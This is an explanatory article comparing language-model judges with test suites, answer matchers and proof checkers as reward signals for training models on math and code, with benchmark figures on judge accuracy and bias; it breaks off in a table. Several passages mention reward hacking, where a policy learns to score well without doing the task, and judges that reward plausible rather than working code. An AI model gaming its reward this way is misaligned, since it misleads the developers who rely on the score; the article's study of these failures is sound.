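# Model judges in place of tests and proof checkers: when judgment is a worse training signal for math and code

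## What is a check, and what is a model's judgment?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a checker or a judge. A checker is a program that decides correctness by fixed rules, for example by running tests. A judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. Judges can be quicker to set up and can grade tasks that no checker can handle, but developers also use them where a checker would have worked. How much this hurts training depends on the mistakes each grader makes and what the model learns from them.

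### The training loop

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. Developers take a prompt, such as a competition problem, and sample responses from the model being trained, called the policy. A grader gives each response a numerical score. An optimization step then adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable, and the loop repeats. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because optimizing the score alone can ruin the model's fluency or lead to reward hacking, where the model finds ways to score well without doing the task better.

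In the basic version of this loop, the policy is updated using only one score per response. The score doesn't include the grader's reasons, such as a gap it found in an induction. If the grader missed an off-by-one error, the wrong score affects the update just as a correct score of the same value would.

One popular algorithm for the optimization step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to an older method, PPO, which needs a second network about as large as the policy just to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of a group instead. It samples G responses to the same prompt, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives response i the advantage

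$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. The update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, with limits on how much a single step can change.

In the main run of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, each training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled responses to each. Suppose four of the 16 responses to a question are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right response an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is right, its advantage grows to about +3.87.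 If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal, as Luo, Wu and colleagues note in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026).

The formula works the same way wherever the rewards come from. In DeepSeekMath they came from a trained model. Later that year, *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a deterministic function checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. DeepSeek-R1 then used rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, with no reward model, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

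### Three checkers and what they guarantee

A test suite is a set of inputs paired with the outputs that a correct program should produce. The training system runs the candidate program on each input and compares its output with the expected one. A pass shows only that the program was right on those inputs.

An answer matcher does the equivalent job for problems with a single final answer. *Words & Weights* (2026) includes a short one. The code finds the last boxed expression in the response (a box commonly marks the final answer), removes the box, and returns +1 if the contents are equivalent to the reference answer and −1 if they aren't. A response with no box also gets −1, even if its mathematics is good. A match establishes only that the final answer agrees with the reference answer. Clay and colleagues use a 2025 AIME problem that involves counting the pairs of integers between −100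 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117, and a response that guesses 117 gets the same reward as one that factors the equation and counts the pairs.

A proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, takes a theorem and a proof in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows by the system's logical rules. This guarantee is much stronger than a test suite's because it covers every case the theorem covers. But it applies only to the formal statement, so somebody still has to make sure that statement matches the original problem.

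A check can pass an incorrect solution or fail a correct one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists unit tests, symbolic mathematics and proof checking among the domains for RLVR, mentions only the first error. The second is one of the main reasons developers bring in judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is more accurate, saying that the reliability of a rule-based reward depends on whether the rule is correct and how much it covers.

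### Forms of model judgment

Model judgments vary in how much outside evidence constrains them. A reference-based judge has the most, because it receives the question, the response and the known correct answer, and only has to decide whether the response agrees with that answer. *VerifyBench* (2025) represents a reference-free reward as a function R(q, r) of the question and the response, and a reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), which also takes the ground truth as an input. A reference-based judge can also give a graded score, which leaves more room for taste than deciding whether two answers match. In one baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a judge compares the response with a reference answer and awards 1 to 10 points, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

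Even without an answer key, a judge with tools can gather evidence before it rules, by running the code or doing a calculation. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) combines tool-augmented judges with rubrics. A program's output is a fact, but the model still chooses what to run and interprets the result.

A rubric judge marks each criterion on a weighted written list as met or not met. The reward is typically the weighted share of criteria met. *AutoRule* (2025) uses the simplest version, a plain average of yes-or-no marks, and argues that narrow binary questions give a judge less room for error than a continuous score does. A criterion can be exact ("returns 0 for an empty list") or loose ("explains the approach clearly"), but in both cases the model's judgment alone determines whether a response meets it. On hard-to-verify tasks in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy network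 both writes responses and grades them with the guidance of a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains both skills.

A reward model is a network trained to output a score. Its usual training data are preference labels, verdicts that one of two responses to a prompt is better. The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues set out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026):

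$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the left side is the probability that a labeler prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If A leads by one point, the labeler has a 73% chance of preferring it, and if A leads by two points, the chance is 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing, and no particular score means "correct".

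How closely a reward model tracks correctness therefore depends on its labels. The reward model in DeepSeekMath learned from labels produced by a rule that checked whether the answers were correct. The helpfulness model in DeepSeek-R1 learned from 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions, with labels from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of a correctness check. The developers queried DeepSeek-V3 four times per pair, shuffled the order of the two responses to cancel any bias toward the first or second position, and kept only pairs with a clear gap in the averaged score.

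The least grounded form of model judgment is a preference label from a model with no reference or tools. The model reads two responses and picks the better one, so its choice depends only on what it can work out by reading.

Published work does not use distinct names for checks and model judges. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a "verifier" that is a trained language model. AutoRule also calls its judges "verifiers", and calls their output "rule-based rewards", the phrase that DeepSeek-R1 uses for answer matching and test cases. Conversely, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls a set of fixed rules a "rule-based reward model". It is therefore safer to classify a grader by what computes its score than by its name, and to count it as a judge if a language model's output decides the score.

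### Error rates, precision and recall

A grader that accepts or rejects each answer can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of all wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of all right answers that it rejects.

Precision and recall also measure a grader's errors. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, so it equals one minus the false negative rate.

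A judge's precision depends on how hard the problems are. If a judge with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% grades 1,000 responses, 500 of which are right, it accepts 450 right answers and 25 wrong ones, for a precision of about 95%. If the same judge grades 1,000 responses to harder problems, only 100 of which are right, it accepts 90 right answers and 45 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.5%, but its precision drops to 67%, so a third of the rewards go to wrong answers.

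All of these figures depend on knowing which answers are right. Liu and colleagues used human annotators for the cases where their automatic graders disagreed. A study that instead treats a checker's verdict as the truth will count the checker's mistakes as mistakes by the judge.

### Two programs for a median

An invented example shows how different graders can score the same two answers. The task is to return the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has even length.

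```
# Program A
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(values)      # put the values in order
    middle = len(ordered) // 2    # find the middle position
    return ordered[middle]        # return the middle value

# Program B
def median(v):
    s = sorted(v); n = len(s)
    return (s[(n-1)//2] + s[n//2]) / 2
```

Program A is easy to read but wrong, since it returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5. Program B is correct, though it has no comments. It averages the values at the two middle positions, which are the same position when the length is odd, so it needs no separate case for even-length lists.

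A suite with the lists [7], [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3, 4] distinguishes the two programs. Program A fails the last test and gets 0, Program B gets 1, and in a GRPO group of just these two the advantages are −1 and +1. This result depends on which lists are in the suite. If the only even-length test had been [1, 5, 5, 9], Program A would have returned 5, the correct answer, and both programs would have passed.

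A reference-based judge compares each program with a known solution, without running the program. In this example, the known solution handles even lengths in an explicit "if" branch. Program A has no such branch, and a competent judge will probably reject it for that reason. Program B has no such branch either, but its index arithmetic does the same job. The judge has to work this out to accept Program B, and a judge that goes by resemblance to the known solution will record a false negative.

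For a preference label, the judge sees both programs and picks the one it considers better. Program A has a docstring, sensible names and a comment on every line, so the judge could easily prefer it. If the training code then gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0, Program A's advantage is +1 and Program B's is −1. This update is as large as the one from the tests but points in the opposite direction. A label favoring B would give an update in the right direction, but it would not show that B is correct, because the judge picks a winner even when both programs are wrong.

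### Why developers use judges where a check exists

DeepSeek's V3 report recommends rules over judges wherever possible, because rules resist manipulation. The R1 team chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks after seeing that such models are prone to reward hacking in large training runs. DeepSeek-V4 still uses rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and a rubric-guided judge for the rest. But there are practical reasons to use a judge even for easily verified tasks.

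The most obvious drawback of tests is that someone has to write them and a machine has to run them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says that rule-based rewards have "zero latency" and "infinite scalability", which is roughly true of comparing two short strings but not of executing code. DeepSeek-V4's developers built a platform to run programs and agents during training and evaluation, on which a single cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, some of them complete virtual machines. A model judge also uses computation, since every verdict takes a pass through a large model, but it needs no test cases or working copy of the software.

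Answers also come in too many forms for one set of matching rules. One half can appear as 1/2, as 0.5 or in words, and harder problems end in formulas, sequences or several sub-answers. Liu and colleagues report that rewriting the rules for each new task is laborious, and that a matcher misses some correct answers because it cannot extract them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a similar reason for one of its three reward types, a judge that scores responses against a reference answer: well-designed rules have high precision, but the judge avoids their false negatives. However, Liu and colleagues point out that when the task is to simplify an expression, an equivalent but unsimplified answer should fail, and that both tools and language models tend to pass it.

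A third motive is that pass/fail rewards can carry very little information. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce one exact film quotation, with a reward only for the complete string. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the task. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. For the AIME problem, they also built a judge that gives partial credit for any of five intermediate results in the correct solution. They conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behavior that the starting model almost never shows, but they call the setup idealized because it involves a single problem. The judge was also looking for known results, which gives its scores a much firmer basis than a general impression of quality would. Partial credit doesn't require a judge, either. A test suite can base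 the reward on the fraction of tests passed, and for the quotation, Clay and colleagues measured how many edits separated the output from the target.

The remaining reason is that tests do not measure everything people want from an answer. A program can pass its tests and still be slow, insecure or impossible to maintain. *Themis* (2026) trains reward models that score code on several criteria. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone, and the model solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Judges are the obvious remedy for such faults, but sometimes another rule is enough. To reduce the language mixing, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, even though this slightly lowered performance.

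## How often do judges get checkable code and answers right?

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it answers that a checker has already graded, hide the grades, and count how often the two agree. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for code. It uses 1,055 programming-contest problems from 2023 to 2025, with solutions sampled from strong models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A solution counts as good if it passed all the unit tests and bad if it failed any. For each item, the judge sees a good and a bad response to the same problem and has to pick the good one without running any code. A judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

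The 5,352 pairs cover three tasks. In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge compares two solutions. In code repair (2,409 pairs), it sees a broken program with its error message and compares two fixes. In test generation (840 pairs), it compares two proposed tests, each an input with an expected output, and has to pick the one whose expected output is correct. Jiang and colleagues told general-purpose judges to write their own solution before comparing, and allowed no ties. Every judge saw every pair in both orders, and the accuracies below are averages over the two orders.

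| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-14B | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 57.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the 26 judges. Scores differed most between thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the rest. Every non-thinking judge averaged below 60%. Even Self-Taught-70B, a non-thinking model trained to evaluate responses, averaged 56.4%, while the much smaller thinking model Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train judges contains too little code and too much general human preference.

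Each pair in the benchmark needs a right and a wrong solution, so the benchmark excludes problems for which the models wrote only right or only wrong ones. That makes the set a fair match for GRPO, which gets no training signal from such problems either. Scores on the "hard" split need more caution, because Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many top judges got them right. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 98.9% on the easy code-generation pairs to 62.2% on the hard ones, but low scores on the hard pairs are partly a result of this sorting. The sorting also helps explain how Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could score 41.8% on them, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

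### One right answer among several wrong ones

An accuracy of 82% on pairs overstates a judge's usefulness for training and answer selection, which usually involve more than two responses. If a judge picks the right answer from a pair with probability p, and its errors are independent, a right answer beats all k wrong ones with probability pᵏ. At 82%, a right answer beats four wrong ones 45% of the time. In a GRPO group of 16 with four right answers, each right answer beats all 12 wrong ones 9% of the time.

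Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test. They sampled five solutions per problem, compared right solutions with all the wrong ones, and gave credit only when the judge picked the right solution every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 42.5% on code by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't directly test the 45%, because a problem could have one to four wrong solutions. On single pairs, the same judge was right 90.5% of the time for Claude's code and 72.9% for Gemini's. If errors were independent, those accuracies would give success rates of 67% to 90% for Claude's code and 28% to 73% for Gemini's, depending on the number of wrong solutions. Both results fall within these ranges.

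Real errors are not fully independent. A judge that misreads a problem will probably get several comparisons on it wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer problems and leaves more problems with no errors than the formula predicts. A reward based on the share of comparisons won is also less sensitive to a single wrong verdict than one that requires winning every comparison. But comparing every pair in a group of 16 takes 120 verdicts, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

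Scoring each response separately takes only 16 verdicts, but it produces many ties. When Jiang and colleagues asked ten thinking judges to rate single solutions from 1 to 5, the good and bad solutions got the same rating in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B rated the good solution higher in 46% of pairs, rated the bad one higher in 7%, and tied the remaining 47%. When its two ratings differed, it favored the good solution 86% of the time, compared with 77% in forced comparisons. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did worse, rating the bad solution higher more often than the good one. A tie does less harm in GRPO than a reversed verdict, because tied responses get the same advantage, but nearly half of QwQ-32B's right-wrong pairs would still give the policy no signal about which program works.

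### Order, length and other cues

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, and averaging over both orders hides how much. In CodeJudgeBench, swapping the two responses changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored the second response on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better in code generation when the right answer came first, and in code repair when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

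In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested other cues on the same pairs by adding one-line notes about the two responses to the judge's prompt, without changing the code. One note described the first response as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. With this note, the accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-4B on code repair rose from 74.4% to 84.0% when the first response was right, and fell from 79.8% to 67.5% when it was wrong. On test generation, the accuracy of a GPT model from OpenAI dropped from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note credited the right answer with rich formatting and engaging trivia.

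Length has no consistent effect on model judges' choices. A note that called the first response extended and highly detailed made Qwen3-4B less likely to choose it. But *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges of chat-based programming help preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. The labels were developers' choices, so this result concerns preference, not correctness.

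A training pipeline can leave such notes out of its prompts and run each comparison in both orders, but it has less control over what the policy writes around its code. Jiang and colleagues gave 12 judges the same solutions in three forms. Average accuracy was 71.4% with the full response, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed. The differences are small, but they suggest that judges use the writer's explanation as evidence, and in training the policy writes that explanation.

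The question the judge answers can matter more than any of these cues. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of realistic coding tasks, ran hidden tests on models' code and also had a judge rate the code's relevance and helpfulness. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 43.5%, but the judge scored it only 6.11. Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick passed less often and scored above 9. The judge may have followed its instructions exactly, but training on its ratings would reward plausible code over working code.

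### Math answers with and without a reference

JudgeBench, an earlier set of response pairs with objectively correct labels, no longer separates the best judges. Jiang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on JudgeBench's coding problems, whose wrong answers came from weaker models such as GPT-4o. Newer sets such as RewardBench 2 are harder. In RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four responses, so guessing gives 25%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports accuracies of 88.5% for Anthropic's Opus with thinking and 82.7% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, both on a sample of 300 items. These figures are not for math alone, because RewardBench 2 also covers other subjects.

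In mathematics, giving a judge the reference answer changes the task more than using a better judge does. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) includes a manual check of reference-based judges on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 100 judgments from each model. Gemma-2-27B had a false positive rate of 15% and Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of 4%, both with no false negatives. GPT-4o had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10%. Every error involved units. The reference answer had already settled the mathematics, so the judges only had to decide how strict to be about notation. Clearer instructions about units might prevent many of these errors.

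*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) compares model judges with human labels on 80 solutions. A judge that graded only the final answer agreed with the humans almost perfectly, even though it was the small model GPT-4o-mini. A single judge that assessed the whole solution, including the reasoning, agreed with them poorly. The missing reference explains only part of this difference, because grading a written argument is also harder than matching an answer.

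Even a judge given a reference does not always follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines what it calls knowledge-driven failures in question answering, where a judge should grade answers against the provided reference regardless of what else it has learned.

### Grading without a reference means solving the problem

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple model of why the reference matters so much. A reference-free judge has nothing to compare the answer with except its own solution. In their model, it solves the problem, accepts the answer if the two agree, and rejects it otherwise. Let c be the probability that the judge's own solution is right, and ρ the probability that the judge arrives at the same wrong answer as the response when the response is wrong. The judge then accepts a share c of the right answers and a share ρ of the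 wrong ones. Its ability to tell them apart is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + c - \rho)$$

The AUC is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

Suppose each question has k possible answers, and the judge's mistakes are independent of the policy's and spread evenly over the wrong options. Then ρ = (1 − c)/(k − 1). With four options and a judge that solves 70% of the questions, ρ is 0.1 and the AUC is 0.8. If the judge solves only 25%, the same as guessing, ρ is 0.25 and the AUC is 0.5. Under these assumptions, a judge is useful only if c > 1/k. For the same c, the AUC is higher on questions with open-ended answers, because two independent mistakes rarely coincide. As k grows, ρ approaches zero and the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2.

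Chen and colleagues tested this by recording a judge's scores while a checker made all the decisions. On research mathematics, where the judge could solve almost no problems itself, its scores were no better than chance. Its scores were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. The judge's published benchmark accuracy overstated the competence it needed for grading, partly because the model had probably seen the benchmark.

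They also point out that a judge can beat chance by rating the difficulty of the question and ignoring the answer, if easy questions tend to get both right answers and high scores. Comparing only answers to the same question removes this effect. GRPO does this by subtracting the average score for each question's group of answers, so a judge whose apparent accuracy comes from spotting easy questions contributes nothing to training.

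Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model has limits. Sometimes a judge can catch an error without solving the whole problem, such as by checking units or a boundary case. Code offers many such shortcuts, because a single failing input proves a program wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor. It traced the call for 35 and 21 by hand and noticed that the program would keep calling itself with the same two numbers. This shortcut doesn't help a judge accept a program, which requires confidence about every input.

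### Judges and policies make some of the same mistakes

If the judge and the policy tend toward the same wrong answers, ρ in the formula rises and the judge approves more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this tendency on multiple-choice questions. Across pairs of 71 models, when both models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

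We can use these rates in the four-option example. If the judge is wrong on 30% of the questions the policy gets wrong, and agrees with the policy in 60% of those cases, then ρ is 0.18 instead of 0.1. But the judge is probably wrong more often than that on questions the policy gets wrong. If it is wrong on 60% of them and the agreement rate stays the same, ρ rises to 0.36, which means the judge approves more than a third of the policy's wrong answers.

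Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. As expected, each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had missed. A policy trained against such a judge would lose reward for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

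The evidence for code is thinner. In CodeJudgeBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 6 points below the average of 12 judges on code it had written itself, but only 1 to 3 points below on code by the two Gemini models, which would fit a blind spot for its own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such pattern, scoring 11 points above average on both its own code and Claude's. The 12 judges averaged 62% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, compared with 79% on Claude's. A stronger policy's mistakes are harder to see, whether or not the judge is related to it.

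Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, n judges with average error correlation r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these ten are equivalent to about 3.5.

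### Judges trained on test results

If general-purpose judges are poor substitutes for tests, an obvious remedy is to train a judge to predict test results. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) did this in *Aletheia* with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They sampled programs for contest problems from open models, ran the tests, and built lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test. They then used GRPO to train the judge, rewarding it for picking that program. The training lists were easy because the programs came from small models and the wrong ones passed at most half of the tests.

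On new problems of the same kind, the 14B judge picked the right program 88.0% of the time, where guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. The 7B judge reached 74.8% and the 1.5B judge 49.6%. The 14B judge's accuracy fell only to 83.7% when stronger models had written the programs, and to the same figure when the researchers made wrong programs look better and right ones look worse. It fell to 66.8% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests.

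That last result is the most worrying for training because, as a policy improves, more of its failures are likely to be near misses, such as a program that fails only on an overflow or an empty list. A test suite that contains the relevant case catches these as easily as it catches completely wrong programs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues recommend including harder comparisons in the training data, so a judge of this size can probably score above 66.8%.

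Raising the limit on the 14B judge's training responses from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens increased its accuracy on new problems from 73.2% to 88.0%, but it also raised the cost of each training step from about $9 to $37. Since the labels came from running tests, a judge like this makes most sense for code that has no tests, which is what its developers intended it for.

### What changed with the judges of 2026

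Early judges of code were too lenient. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts on individual Java and Python functions with test results. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, still accepted half of the wrong functions. Later judges were too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), when GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts, it accepted none of the buggy programs from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but rejected 58.5% of the correct ones.

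Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's study on the same programs and with the same scoring, using six models from 2026, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. With a prompt that asked only for a verdict, the average false negative rate fell from 41.9% to 14.9%, and the false positive rate from 11.5% to 6.8%. This is unusually clear evidence that judges have improved, because only the judges and some of their settings changed.

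Some of the remaining error came from wrong labels. Farrag found that one benchmark's released tests defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. On a corrected set that also included Java programs, the false positive rate was 1.0% and the false negative rate was 10.6%. Farrag then looked for counterexamples, mostly among programs that judges had rejected, and found defects in 79 programs labeled correct. Removing these and making a few other corrections cut the false negative rate to 3.7%. Because the search focused on rejected programs, it was more likely to find label errors where the judges were right, and the true rate may lie between the two figures. With either false negative rate, a judge has a precision of about 91% if only 100 of 1,000 responses are right.

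Judges still become stricter when they have to give more than a verdict. When Farrag's judges also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, their false negative rate on the corrected set rose from 10.6% to 16.0%, while their false positive rate barely changed.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found the same lopsided errors in hardware design. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. In each pair, one module passes its simulation and the other fails, and the judge sees one module at a time. The table shows results for six of the 12 judges.

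| Judge | Accuracy | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.4% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The 12 judges produced a total of 325 false negatives and 59 false positives. They misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements that were not in the specification, and objected to legal but newer syntax. When Mahmud drew five verdicts per module from three of the models, 93% to 94% of the modules got the same verdict all five times, so a majority vote mostly reproduced the original mistakes. Reasoning before the verdict helped. GPT-4.1 rose from 70% to 86% when it had to trace the logic first. Telling models to trace the logic after giving a verdict brought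 no improvement.

The 97% here and the 82% on CodeJudgeBench are not directly comparable. Most of the bugs in Mahmud's set came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are much weaker than the best judges, while the bugs in CodeJudgeBench came from some of the strongest models of 2025 working on contest problems. On 42 designs that had both real and inserted bugs, Mahmud's judges missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had inserted by changing a single operator. Judges in training face real mistakes by a capable policy, so results on inserted bugs will tend to overstate their accuracy.

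A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason, since a strict judge catches many bugs simply by rejecting most of what it sees. In Mahmud's audit, the judges named the actual defect in 94% of their correct rejections, but the weakest judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%.

Better judges can still miss failures that a check using very little compute would catch. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a judge that accepted programs that do not parse, meaning they break the programming language's grammar and cannot run. The study also used two judges to score models whose coding ability had been damaged, counting a problem as solved if the judge accepted any of 32 attempts. Scores fell by about 16 points with the weaker judge but only 3 with the stronger one.

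## Does a judge that can run code match a test suite?

A judge with an interpreter can gather the same kind of evidence as a test suite. For example, it can detect that a program does not parse, an error that the judge in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* missed even though its prompt included a reference solution. Running code has made judges more accurate on many hard problems, sometimes only after training, but not as reliable as a good test suite.

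### Adding tools to an ordinary judge

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds tools to a model judge that compares two responses. In an initial domain assessment, a language model answers set questions about each response, such as whether running code might help or whether the text contains arithmetic worth checking. The answers determine whether the system runs a code tool, a math tool or a fact checker that searches the web. If no tool looks useful for either response, the system falls back on the ordinary judge. If tools look useful for only one response, it falls back half the time, at random.

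Each chosen tool then examines the two responses separately. The code tool is OpenAI's code interpreter, told to think of unit tests for a student's program and run them. It can run many tests but passes on only its final conclusion. The math tool is the same interpreter, told to act as a math tutor. Finally, a model reads the task, both responses and the tools' conclusions, and picks the better response. It is told only to take the tool output into account, so it can overrule a failed test.

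For code, Findeis and colleagues used 310 competition problems from the APPS collection, pairing an existing correct solution with a GPT-4 solution that had failed the tests. Judges without tools picked the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while judges with tools picked it about 71% to 72% of the time. A GPT-3.5-Turbo judge rose from 31% to 71%, and ArenaHard, a GPT-4o judge that writes its own answer before comparing, rose from 38% to 72%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges without tools favored GPT-4's solutions because they resembled the judges' own writing. If so, part of the gain came from giving the judges evidence other than style. Even with tools, the judges chose the failing program in more than a quarter of pairs, whereas the original tests had identified it in every pair.

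On HumanEval's short Python problems and their versions in other languages, the GPT-4-class judges were already more than 97% accurate without tools. Adding tools lowered their accuracy by up to 9 points, perhaps because the execution pipeline added noise. When GPT-4o had the interpreter and web search but no domain assessment or separate final step, it did no better than without tools and often failed to return a usable verdict.

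The math results were mixed. Findeis and colleagues took 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had failed and paired its wrong answers with the correct ones. The judges with tools picked the correct answer about 56% of the time, and ArenaHard without tools beat all of them. In one of the problems, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year, and the question is how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. Both responses calculate that the tree pays for itself in 12 years, but one answers 12 and the other 13, because the first profit comes in year 13. Code can confirm that 90 ÷ 7.5 is 12, but that doesn't settle which answer is right, because the disagreement is about what the question means. On RewardMATH, a set of 483 problems, tools raised ArenaHard from 87.9% to 92.6% and a GPT-4o judge with a simpler prompt from 75.4% to 92.8%.

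### Training a judge to use its tools

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to write and run Python while judging. A judge earned the full reward if it picked the better response, followed the output format and ran code at most three times, with no errors. A correct pick that broke these rules earned a tenth as much. The table shows the share of response pairs each judge got right. The code pairs come from CodeJudgeBench, and the math pairs come from a set of competition problems.

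| Judge | Task | No tools | Tools, before training | Tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 34.5% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
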